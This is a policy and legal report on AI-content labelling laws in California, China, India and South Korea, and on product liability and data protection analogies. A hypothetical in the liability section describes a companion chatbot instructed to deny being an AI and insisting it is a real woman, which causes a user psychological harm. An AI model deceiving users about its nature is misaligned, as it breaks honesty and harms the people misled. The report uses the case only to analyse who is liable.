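Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit, but Indicator found that the result depended on the generator, the upload device and the platform. The test was also fairly easy, because it used well-known generators and didn't include people who deliberately remove marks.

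Some of the failures happened because the generator marked its images in a format that the platform's labelling system didn't read. Meta's generator recorded that its images were artificial in a metadata field defined by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't because they weren't reading that field. Google and OpenAI put similar information in Content Credentials instead.

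California's rules address this problem for both providers and platforms. Since 30 September, providers have had to use marks that comply or work with widely recognised industry standards, and from January, platforms must look for marks in widely adopted formats. A platform that reads only one of two established formats may therefore violate the Act. Platforms can't find marks that were lost before upload, so the March results show the platforms' failures better than they predict how much content the new duties will identify.

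The detection tools also started badly. EBU Spotlight (2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and other companies introduced detectors around the summer of 2026. But when Indicator and WITNESS surveyed 13 companies in August, they found detectors for only six and fooled all but one of them, Indicator reported. The duties had applied for less than two weeks, so some companies may have been late. A detector that people can fool is a more serious problem than a missing one, because a viewer may trust a wrong result more than no result.

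### Cameras and phones from 2028

Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders will have to offer a mark that records the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The duty covers devices first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. The mark must be on by default, to the extent technically feasible and compatible with established standards.

The Assembly committee describes the plan as labelling AI content "fake" and much real content "real", then displaying both labels online. A camera maker knows that its device recorded a scene, which no AI company could confirm. If a guest photographed a hotel pool full of rubbish and the hotel claimed the picture was AI-generated, the phone's mark would help her rebut the claim. It wouldn't prove that the scene was genuine, since she could have thrown the rubbish in herself or photographed a fake picture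 on a screen. Most people will keep their old phones for years, so a missing mark won't be a good reason to distrust a photograph.

### What a violation costs

The standard civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately for covered providers, large platforms and device makers. If a company commits $v$ violations for $d$ days, the penalty is

$$5{,}000 \times v \times d \text{ dollars}.$$

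A violation that lasts 30 days costs a company $150,000. If the company also fails to offer a detection tool and a court counts this separately, the total is $300,000. The Act doesn't specify whether each unmarked picture is a separate violation. The rule on counting days suggests that it isn't, but if a court disagreed, a company whose app makes 1,000 unmarked pictures a day would owe $5 million a day.

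Unlike the EU's maximum fines, California's penalty doesn't depend on turnover. After 24 days, one continuing violation would cost $120,000, which is close to the AI Act's maximum for a firm with a turnover of EUR 4 million. The same violation would have to continue for more than 160 years to reach the AI Act's maximum for a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion. The penalty is therefore a serious threat to small app companies, while a large lab or platform would probably worry more about its reputation or a court order.

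The rule that counts each day as a separate violation doesn't mention hosting sites or licensees. A hosting site that knowingly offers one generator that doesn't mark its output for a year might therefore owe only $5,000, unless a court counts each download as a violation. Daily counting still applies to a licensee that is also a covered provider when it breaks its own marking duty.

The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, and they recover their legal costs if they win. The Act gives deceived viewers no right to sue, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes. SB 1000 ends earlier lawsuits over conduct that is no longer a violation, such as failing to offer a visible label in August.

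### Other states and possible challenges

Companies will increasingly face similar rules in other states. Washington has enacted the same provenance requirements as California and Utah, effective February 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. In Utah, the attorney general can add a $2,500 fee to the $5,000 civil penalty. A platform that builds a provenance display for California can probably use it in all three states, so each new law of this kind should cost less to follow than the first.

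A federal law could replace these state rules, although in August 2026 Morgan Lewis described federal efforts as early-stage. Courts could also block the rules. The Assembly committee notes that legal proceedings have blocked two earlier California laws on election deepfakes. One required platforms to remove or label certain content before elections, and the other banned people from distributing some deceptive election material. The AI Transparency Act is easier to defend because it doesn't ban any content or ask officials to decide what is deceptive, but a company could still challenge it on free speech grounds because it forces companies to publish information.

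## Labelling laws in China, India and South Korea

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to generating services, social networks, app stores and uploaders. Social networks must check uploads for AI marks, as California will require of large platforms from January 2027. They must also label an unmarked picture if the uploader declares that AI made it or if the platform detects signs of AI. India and South Korea introduced narrower rules in early 2026.

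| Country | Who has the main duties | A business that only uses an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| China | Generating service, app store, platform and uploader | Must declare AI content when it posts it |
| India | Services that let people create or spread AI content | Affected mainly through the platform it posts on |
| South Korea | Businesses that offer AI products or services | No duty |

### What a generating service must add in China

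The Measures distinguish "explicit" labels, which people can see or hear, from "implicit" labels, machine-readable marks in the file. If the image app from the hotel example served the Chinese public, the app company would have to add both, whereas the EU makes the deployer responsible for the visible label.

Explicit labels are compulsory only where content could confuse or mislead the public. This limit excludes few popular products. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, which sets the technical details, lists chatbots, writing tools, voice imitation and text-to-image services as typical cases. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates its requirements:

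| Content | Explicit label |
|---|---|
| Text | A short notice or a raised "AI" at the beginning, end or middle |
| Image | Words at the edge or corner, at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Video | Words of the same relative size on the opening frame, for at least two seconds |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" |

The words would have to be at least 60 pixels high on a hotel picture 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 high. The audio rhythm is less intrusive than a spoken notice, but listeners who haven't learned it won't understand it.

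The implicit label goes in a metadata field called "AIGC" (AI-generated content). It records that AI made the content, which service made it and the unique number the service gave it. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. The Cyberspace Administration of China explains in a question-and-answer text published with the Measures (*关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知*, 2025) that watermarks in media files and hidden labels in text are still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs.

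This choice makes the law much easier to follow for an app company that rents its model from a lab. The company can write the metadata and add the visible label itself, so it doesn't need the lab's help, even for text. But a screenshot removes the metadata. The standard also makes signing the metadata optional, so someone could add a false "AIGC" entry to a genuine photograph. The Measures prohibit forged labels, but a platform that reads an unsigned entry can't tell who wrote it.

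Article 9 lets a service provide a copy without the visible label if the customer asks for one and the user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling. The service must keep records of the transaction for at least six months. The travel company could then put its own label where it suits the advertisement's design, but the metadata has to stay in the file.

### Whether a company that only supplies a model has a duty

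Articles 4 and 5 of the Measures put the labelling duties on "service providers" in AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The standard defines a provider of generation services as anyone who offers them to the public, "including through programmable interfaces". A lab that sells API access to anyone who signs up may therefore have to label its output, even if other companies build all the apps. A lab that supplies one company under a private contract has a better argument that it doesn't serve the public.

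An older regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), supports that argument. These interim rules for generative AI don't apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering a generative service to the public in mainland China. Someone who only publishes a model's weights probably has no labelling duty either, since they don't run a generative service.

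Chinese law also covers companies that develop the underlying models and systems, which it calls "technical supporters". According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by the research group Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), these companies must assess their systems' security, manage training data responsibly and, if their tools edit faces or voices, obtain consent from the people concerned. OCPL treats them as part of the chain of responsibility for labelling, but the Measures don't give them a labelling duty of their own. Many companies hold both roles. DeepSeek, for example, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot.

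Some suppliers help their partners label content, though they have no clear duty to do so. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the AI developer SenseTime gave its partners documentation and APIs for adding labels. This help is easy to offer because the labels are added after the content is generated.

### How platforms sort uploads

When someone posts the hotel picture on a Chinese social network, the platform first looks for the "AIGC" field. What it does next depends on what it finds:

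| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Value it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the picture as AI-generated | The picture is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but a declaration from the uploader | The picture may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The picture is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | Nothing | None |

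If an uploader says they used AI, their content gets only a "may be" label, because the platform hasn't confirmed the claim. This seems overcautious, since few people have a reason to falsely claim that AI made their picture.

In the first three cases, the platform also writes its own name and a number for the post into the metadata. This adds a mark to pictures that were uploaded without one, and the next platform can read it if the file stays intact. For pictures from models run on home computers, this is the most useful part of the Chinese system. No company had to mark the hotel guest's fake picture of a dirty pool when she made it. If she had posted it on a Chinese network, the network could still have labelled and marked it if she declared it or the network detected traces of AI.

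Yu Yonghe, a senior official at China's Cyberspace Administration, explains in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that the metadata keeps only the most recent platform's details, to save platforms money. If a picture moved through three networks, the file would name only the third.

It's less clear how hard a platform has to look for unmarked AI content. OCPL describes active detection as a duty, but Yu writes that the system doesn't require platforms to detect AI content, because they differ in what they can recognise. Article 6 fits Yu's reading better, because it specifies what a platform must do when it detects traces of AI but sets no standard for finding them. If so, a platform with poor detection software could comply even if most of its undeclared AI videos went unlabelled, and its main reason to do better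 would be the regulator's campaigns.

### What app stores check

An app store must ask each developer whether its app generates content with AI. If the app does, the store must check the developer's materials on labelling before listing it. The check covers small developers that a regulator might never notice, and the store can refuse an app that doesn't comply.

But a store that reviews paperwork may not find out whether the labels work, and a later update could remove them. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (September 2026) reported that Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had tightened their vetting and were rechecking apps already in their stores. Store checks also don't cover people who download model weights from a hosting site, because Article 7 applies only to platforms that distribute applications.

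### What users must declare

Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a Chinese platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Article 10 has no exemption for private use, so the duty applies to a hotel guest as well as a travel company. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

The duty depends on the honesty of people who may want to deceive others. The travel company could lose bookings by declaring that its picture is AI-generated, and the same declaration would make the guest's complaint unconvincing.

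Under a rule China's regulator introduced in May 2026, uploaders must choose a content category before they can publish a short video, which makes it harder to forget to declare AI-generated content. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) says the categories include AI-generated content, fictional or dramatised content, marketing information, reposted content and personal opinions. Uploaders can mark videos of real events "no label required". The regulator first tried the system on 12 platforms, according to China Daily's *短视频内容标注 content labeling for short videos* (2026), and it told platforms to apply the system to older videos too.

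An uploader can still lie by choosing the wrong category. The list also creates a problem for honest advertisers, because an AI-generated advertisement is both AI content and marketing, but Xinhua describes uploaders choosing one label. If the travel company chose "marketing information", viewers wouldn't learn from that label that AI had made the beach, though the company would still have to declare the AI content under Article 10.

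### Enforcement in China

The Measures don't set their own fines. They refer violations to the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities, which apply other laws. The regulator's first large disclosed action over missing labels, in February 2026, targeted uploaders. Li (2026) reports in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* that the regulator ordered platforms including Weibo, Douyin and WeChat to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content.

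In April, the authorities turned to the companies that supply the tools and summoned the operators of three ByteDance products: the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox, and the image and video generator Dreamina. They warned the operators, ordered them to fix their labelling and penalised the staff responsible, according to Jiang (2026) in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. So a large company can face action for poor labelling even when its users posted the content.

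Xinhua's September report gives much larger totals for a campaign against AI misuse, with 5.61 million items removed and action taken against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These figures are a poor measure of how strictly China enforces labelling because the campaign also covered false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors.

Even large removals cover only a small fraction of AI-generated content. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that China produced more than two billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, or about 5.5 million a day. The 543,000 items removed in February equal roughly two and a half hours of that output. Enforcement on this scale can only work by deterring other uploaders or by getting platforms and generators to label more content themselves.

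### How well the Chinese system works

Yu reports that after four months, major generating services such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content and supplied over a billion files with labels, while social networks had added notices to more than 220 million posts. Most chatbot answers never leave the chat, so the gap between the services' and networks' totals does not by itself indicate failure. But Yu gives no figure for the AI posts that the networks missed, which would be needed to judge their performance.

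In a survey by the secretariat of China's cybersecurity standards committee, 76.4% of internet users had noticed more labels a month after the rules began, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show that fewer people were deceived.

OCPL's account of the first ten months is less favourable. OCPL reports that many clearly AI-generated videos on WeChat and the social network Rednote (Xiaohongshu) still had no labels in early June 2026, after several campaigns. This check was informal and had no error rate, but it agrees with the technical evidence. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% on real images with some AI edits. The hotel picture would be in the harder group if the travel company had used AI to add a beach to a real photograph.

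Platforms also label human work as AI by mistake. Rednote and Weibo users complain that this happens to posts they write from popular templates, and some digital artists livestream their drawing to prove the work is their own. Better detection has to reduce these false labels as well as missed AI content. OCPL puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged even 1% of human-made videos could mislabel over a million daily.

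Under the exemption for unlabelled copies, ByteDance's Dreamina puts visible labels on free users' content but lets paying customers have theirs without them. Article 9 doesn't prohibit charging for this, but the price gives free users a reason to look for removal tools, which OCPL found on GitHub and the shopping site Taobao. Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance service aimed at customers abroad, adds no visible label by default. People in China can reach it through a VPN and post the results at home, where only the uploader and the platform are left to label them.

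Platforms' own interests also affect how strictly they police AI content. Rednote wants its users to meet other people, and it handled more than 800,000 AI-run accounts between January and April. It labels undeclared AI posts and limits their reach, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). A platform that earns money from any popular video has less reason to be this strict.

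### India's duty on intermediaries

India's amended Information Technology Rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They place the main labelling duty on "intermediaries" that offer tools for creating or spreading synthetic content, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026). An intermediary is someone who receives, stores or sends information on another person's behalf, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) explains.

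The image app fits this description because it handles its customers' requests and pictures. The social network fits it too. A lab that rents out its model through an API might also fit, because the app forwards its customers' requests to the lab. Someone who only publishes weights doesn't handle other people's information, so the rules probably don't cover them.

In India, intermediaries must add a prominent label and put metadata and a unique identifier in the file. Outlook Money's *India's IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) describes the metadata as "non-removable", but ordinary metadata can be removed. The new rules concern audio-visual content, according to Remfry & Sagar's *IT Intermediary Rules Amended* (2026), so the travel-writing assistant Wayfarer wouldn't have to label its text.

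The travel company isn't an intermediary when it makes a picture for its own advertisement, so it faces different sanctions from a platform. A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its safe harbour under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which protects it from liability for its users' posts. The travel company has no such protection for its own advertisement, so the pressure on it comes mostly from the platform. Summaries of the rules can still give the impression that everyone has the same duty. *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), for example, describes a requirement for both users and platforms to label AI content.

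India's labelling law relies more on fast removal than China's or South Korea's. Intermediaries have three hours to take down unlawful content after it is flagged, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). That could help a hotel defamed by a fake picture much more than a label would, but a platform with so little time may also remove lawful posts to be safe.

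### South Korea's exemption for users

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts its transparency duties on "AI business operators". *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that these include companies that develop AI systems and companies that offer products or services built on somebody else's system. Operators must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI and label its output.

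The law firm Shin & Kim classes Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service based on AI models, as an operator. It classes a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora as only a user, with no duty under the Act. By the same reasoning, the image app company has to label the hotel picture, and the travel company can publish it without adding anything. An advertising agency that generates a famous actress's likeness for a perfume video would also be a user.

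A business can become an operator by offering AI to its own customers. The bank with the chatbot called Emma would probably be an operator, because its service runs on another company's AI. It would then have to give its customers a notice, which the EU requires only from the chatbot's provider.

South Korea's exemption for users makes the law simple for small businesses, but nobody has to relabel an advertisement if the tool's label disappears, which makes the rules for the tool especially important. The enforcement decree allows more flexible labelling for content that stays inside a service than for content that leaves it, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. This is sensible because someone who chats with an AI tool knows where the picture came from, but a stranger who sees it later may not.

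It is less clear which duties apply to a lab that only supplies a model. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act gives little detail on which companies in the supply chain owe which duty. The science ministry's guidelines provide much of this detail, but they aren't binding. The ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration (2026).

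## Product safety and product liability law

An electric kettle has a supply chain much like an AI app's. One company makes the thermostat, another builds the kettle, a third imports it into the EU, and a shop sells it. Product safety law sets out what each company must do to prevent harm, and product liability law determines who pays if somebody gets hurt anyway. The AI Act took much of its structure from the EU's product safety rules.

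| Role | Kettle | Closest match in the hotel example | Main safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component maker | Thermostat maker | Lab that rents out the image model | Usually none for the finished product |
| Manufacturer | Company whose brand is on the kettle | App company | Assess risks, design safely, warn users, recall dangerous products |
| Importer | Company that brings the kettle into the EU | None, if the app company sells directly | Check the manufacturer's work and add its own contact details |
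| Distributor | Shop | App store | Check labels and instructions, and stop selling products it knows are dangerous |

Under the European Commission's Blue Guide (2022), a handbook on EU product rules, a manufacturer that uses subcontractors must keep overall control of the product, get the information it needs from them, and not pass its responsibility on to them. A company whose app uses an AI lab's watermark is in a similar position, but it has less power than a kettle maker that buys thermostats. The kettle maker can test a thermostat itself and can usually buy a similar one elsewhere, while the app company may be unable to test a text watermark unless the lab gives it a detector.

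### Own brands and modified products

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has covered most consumer products since December 2024. Article 13 treats a company as the manufacturer if it sells a product under its own name or substantially modifies one.

A supermarket that sells an own-brand kettle counts as its manufacturer, even if a factory abroad designed and built it. Shoppers rely on the supermarket's name, and authorities can easily find it. The supermarket also chose the factory and can demand test reports. It may know little about thermostats, but the rule gives it a good reason to hire someone who knows more.

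A modification is substantial under Article 13 if it affects the product's safety, the original risk assessment didn't foresee it, and it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Changes that consumers make for their own use don't count. A repair shop that fits an identical thermostat to a kettle isn't a manufacturer, but one that rewires kettles to heat faster could be.

This test depends on what a change does, whereas the European Commission's test for fine-tuners depends mainly on compute. A transparency rule based on Article 13 would therefore cover fine-tuning that uses little compute but teaches a customer service model to claim it is human. The drawback is that a company can't tell whether the rule covers a change until it has trained and tested the model, although any company that cares whether its notices and marks work should do that testing anyway.

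### What the AI Act took over

Article 25 of the AI Act applies similar rules to high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its name or trademark on one that is already on the market
- substantially modifies one
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

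If a bank buys a credit-scoring system and puts its own trademark on it, the bank becomes the provider even if it changes no code. Its contract with the seller may allocate the obligations differently. Article 50 has no rule for rebranding, so a bank that puts its trademark on an ordinary chatbot probably remains a deployer.

When another company takes over as provider, the original provider has to cooperate with it. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An app company that needs a text watermark could use the same three things to learn how the lab's watermark works, find out which texts are too short for it, and test the detector. But Article 25 gives these rights only to new providers of high-risk systems, and the original provider can avoid the duty by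 clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Paragraph 4 requires a written agreement between the provider and any supplier of models, AI systems, tools, services, components or processes. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models aren't, even if their models are open source. The rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

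### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Under the AI Act, a conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems before it goes on sale. A change to the system is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

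The think tank CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are likely to be substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the tool on the latest year of applications or adjusts the scoring weights in the vendor's settings. Both are common, but either could change who gets a job.

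A provider that anticipates many kinds of update in its first assessment will have to reassess the system less often. This rewards careful planning but may tempt providers to describe future changes so broadly that the description means little.

A system that hasn't been modified can also behave differently when another system it relies on is updated. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky an operation is and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert ward staff. An update that makes the first system's estimates more accurate for elderly patients could make the second system's alerts worse, because the second system's maker tested it with the old estimates.

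The same could happen to an app built on a rented language model. If the lab releases a version whose wording is more predictable, the watermark may become harder to detect, even though the app company has changed nothing. The app company needs advance notice of such updates so it can repeat its tests.

CERRE recommends that the AI Office publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications. It also suggests considering a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, though it warns that this would add to companies' work. Such a check could catch the gradual changes that the compute test for fine-tuners misses. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification and on value-chain responsibilities among its plans for 2026.

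### Whether every supplier needs a contract

A second CERRE paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), argues that separate agreements with every supplier would be unworkable. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's AI agent, and that agent uses five models and looks things up on ten websites, the company might need 16 written agreements on a literal reading of Article 25(4). It may not know who all the suppliers are, and the websites' operators may not know that the tool exists, because the agent connects to the sites only while it is running.

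Schnurr would instead have companies pass information along their existing contracts. The recruitment company would make one agreement with the agent's maker, and the maker would get the information it needs from its own suppliers. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4). A supplier could also prohibit high-risk uses in its terms, but this wouldn't protect it if it knew about and accepted such a use.

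This arrangement is more practical, but a company in the middle of the chain can fail to pass information on. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not address what suppliers further up the chain owe each other. If the agent's maker has a weak contract with a model provider, the recruitment company has no claim of its own against that provider.

The opt-out also has little basis in the text of the law. Article 25(2) lets an original provider rule out high-risk uses, but Article 25(4) has no equivalent for suppliers. The European Parliament and Council rewrote both paragraphs in July 2026, after Schnurr's paper came out, and kept this difference. They also added "AI model" to the list in paragraph 4. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a plan to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models.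 A court might therefore be reluctant to let a model provider avoid its duties through a sentence in its terms of use. Schnurr's paper is part of a CERRE research series that received support or input from members including Microsoft, which supplies AI to many other companies. The paper presents its views as the author's own.

Schnurr's proposals for handling sensitive information would suit watermarks well. Suppliers would publish general facts, share more sensitive ones confidentially with customers, and give the most sensitive to an authority or a trusted third party. An AI lab could publish a list of its watermarked models, send its test results to app companies under a confidentiality agreement, and let an independent laboratory examine known ways to remove the mark. Schnurr also wants customers to pass information back to suppliers, so an app company that found a weakness would report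 it to the AI lab.

A duty of this kind in Article 50 would also help app companies that rent a model from a small fine-tuner.

### Compensation for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to implement it in national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Software counts as a product, including software used over the internet. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

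A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists the product's labelling and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it among the factors to consider. Both the manufacturer of the finished product and the maker of a defective component can be liable.

Suppose a small company builds a companion chatbot on a lab's model. The chatbot insists that it is a real woman, and a user who discovers the truth develops a medically recognised depression. If a court finds both the app and the model defective and sets the damages at EUR 40,000, the user can demand the full amount from either company. The companies then have to split it between themselves. If the small company goes bankrupt, the user can still get the money from the lab.

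The lab may have a defence, because a component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. The lab could point out that the app company told the model never to admit being an AI. The user could reply that a safe model would refuse such an instruction. That argument will become stronger if most labs train their models to refuse.

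A fine-tuner that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control can be liable as a manufacturer, but not for a defect in a part that it left unchanged. The Directive also lets a small software supplier protect itself by contract. For example, a bank that builds the supplier's model into its own product can agree to waive its right to recover from the supplier any compensation the bank pays. The injured person can still sue the supplier.

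The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes an image model is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is liable for defects in the model. The exemption is less certain for a business like Black Forest Labs, which gives away some models and sells access to others. A court would have to decide whether the free release is part of its commercial activity. A model with a non-commercial licence probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because the licence doesn't let people use it freely.

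Most people misled by AI content won't be able to claim under the Directive, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A holidaymaker who books a hotel because of an AI-generated image of a beach has lost money and perhaps the enjoyment of the holiday, so they would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

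Even the chatbot's user may struggle to base a claim on a missing AI-interaction notice. Courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. The app company could argue that Article 50 is meant to prevent deception, so the presumption doesn't apply to a user's depression.

### Warnings from suppliers in American law

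American courts have often had to decide whether a component supplier must warn people who use someone else's finished product. The component-parts doctrine generally protects the supplier. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, the supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product and the integration made the product defective.

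DuPont sold Teflon to a company that used it in jaw implants. Many implants broke down and injured patients, but in 1996 a federal appeals court ruled that DuPont wasn't liable. Teflon is safe for many other uses, and DuPont hadn't designed the implants. If every maker of a general-purpose material had to investigate each customer's product, some would stop selling to companies that make useful but risky products.

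By the same reasoning, a lab shouldn't be responsible for an app company's missing AI-interaction notice, because the lab's language model has many other uses and the app company can add the notice itself. The lab would have a weaker defense if its engineers had helped write instructions telling the chatbot to pose as human. The reasoning is also weaker for text watermarks. The doctrine assumes that the buyer of a sound part can make a safe product from it, but an app company can't easily add a watermark to text that the model generated without one.

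Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a maker of prescription drugs usually meets its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who knows the patient and can explain the risks. Courts have made exceptions where this reasoning fails, for example in mass vaccination programmes where doctors did not assess patients individually.

A warning from the software company to the bank alone would protect customers less reliably than a notice in the chat window. The bank knows its customers and could tell them that Emma is an AI. But unlike a doctor, who has a professional duty to put the patient first, the bank may benefit if customers think Emma is human.

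A related rule for industrial suppliers fits AI models better. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn users by actually and reasonably relying on the buyer to warn them, provided the supplier gave the buyer adequate warnings or the buyer already knew the danger. A lab could reasonably rely on a large bank that had agreed to show an AI notice, but it would be harder to justify relying on an anonymous customer that had instructed the model to deny being a machine.

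### Parts that somebody else adds

*Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) raised the opposite problem, because the defendants had made the main product and not the dangerous part. They sold the US Navy equipment such as pumps and turbines, often without the asbestos insulation or parts it needed to work, and the Navy added the asbestos later. Two sailors, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer after exposure to the asbestos, and their families sued the equipment makers.

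The makers argued that they had no duty to warn about asbestos they hadn't supplied. The families preferred a rule under which it was enough that the makers could have foreseen its use. The Supreme Court rejected both positions by six votes to three. It held that under maritime law, a manufacturer must warn if:

1. its product requires a certain part
2. it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended use
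3. it has no reason to believe that users will realise this

The majority thought the equipment makers were often better placed to warn than the parts makers, because they knew the finished machine. But it considered foreseeability too broad a test. Equipment makers would have to imagine everything customers might add, and people might receive so many warnings that they ignored the important ones. The dissenting judges preferred the traditional rule that each company warns about its own products, which is more predictable.

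The case concerned physical danger at sea, so it is only an analogy for AI, but it suggests a sensible way to divide duties between a lab and an app company. Suppose "danger" means the risk of misleading people. A lab's language model doesn't require a human persona like Emma, so the lab would have no duty to warn people merely because a customer might create one. An app company whose product requires a language model knows that people will talk to the combined product, so it should give the AI notice even if customers choose and connect the model themselves.

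The test could also cover the maker of a free interface for image models, which may fall outside Article 50 if it supplies no model. The interface is useless without a model, and its maker knows that the two together can produce realistic fake photographs. The third condition, which concerns whether users will realize the danger, is harder to meet. The hotel guest who makes a picture of a filthy pool knows that AI made it, so warning her would achieve nothing, and only the people who see her post are misled. A rule based on DeVries would have to consider viewers as well as users and require the interface to mark its pictures as AI-generated.

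### Where the comparison fails

A kettle's warning label stays on the kettle, and the people the kettle can burn are usually close to it. An AI-generated picture leaves the app as soon as somebody saves it, and years later it may mislead a stranger who may have no way to find out which app made it. The Product Liability Directive reflects this difference between a product and its content. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of media files, from the definition of a product, so an image app is a product but the pictures it generates are not.

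Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI content can also make people trust unlabelled content more. Safety warnings rarely have this side effect. For example, a "hot surface" sticker on one kettle does not usually lead people to assume that kettles without a sticker are cold.

Recalls also work differently for downloadable models than for physical products. A kettle maker can publish the serial numbers of dangerous kettles and offer refunds, and the kettles that nobody returns will eventually break. If a developer discovers that the watermark in its downloadable image model doesn't work, it can release a better version, but the old weights don't wear out and people can keep copying them.

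EU lawmakers took account of this when they banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Under the Digital Omnibus, if people misuse a system in this way, its provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released it, including whether it was open source. This makes testing before release much more important for downloadable models.

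A thermostat maker loses control of its thermostats when it ships them, but a lab that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer overnight. Under the Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update within their control or from their failure to supply a safety update. A lab with enough continuing control to switch on a watermark for a thousand apps therefore has a weaker claim to a component maker's light duties than the thermostat maker does.

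## Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and requires a company to tell people how it uses their data. Several companies often handle the same data, so the law has to specify which of them must inform people. A company's duties under the GDPR depend on whether it decides why and how to use the data, whereas a system provider's duties under the AI Act depend largely on whose name is on the product.

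### Controllers, processors and joint controllers

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. Processing means doing almost anything with that data, from collecting it to deleting it.

| Role | Who holds it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Whoever decides the purposes and means of the processing | Inform people (Articles 13 and 14) |
| Processor | Whoever processes data on a controller's behalf | Follow the controller's instructions under a contract (Article 28) |
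| Joint controllers | Those who decide the purposes and means together | Arrange who tells people what (Article 26) |

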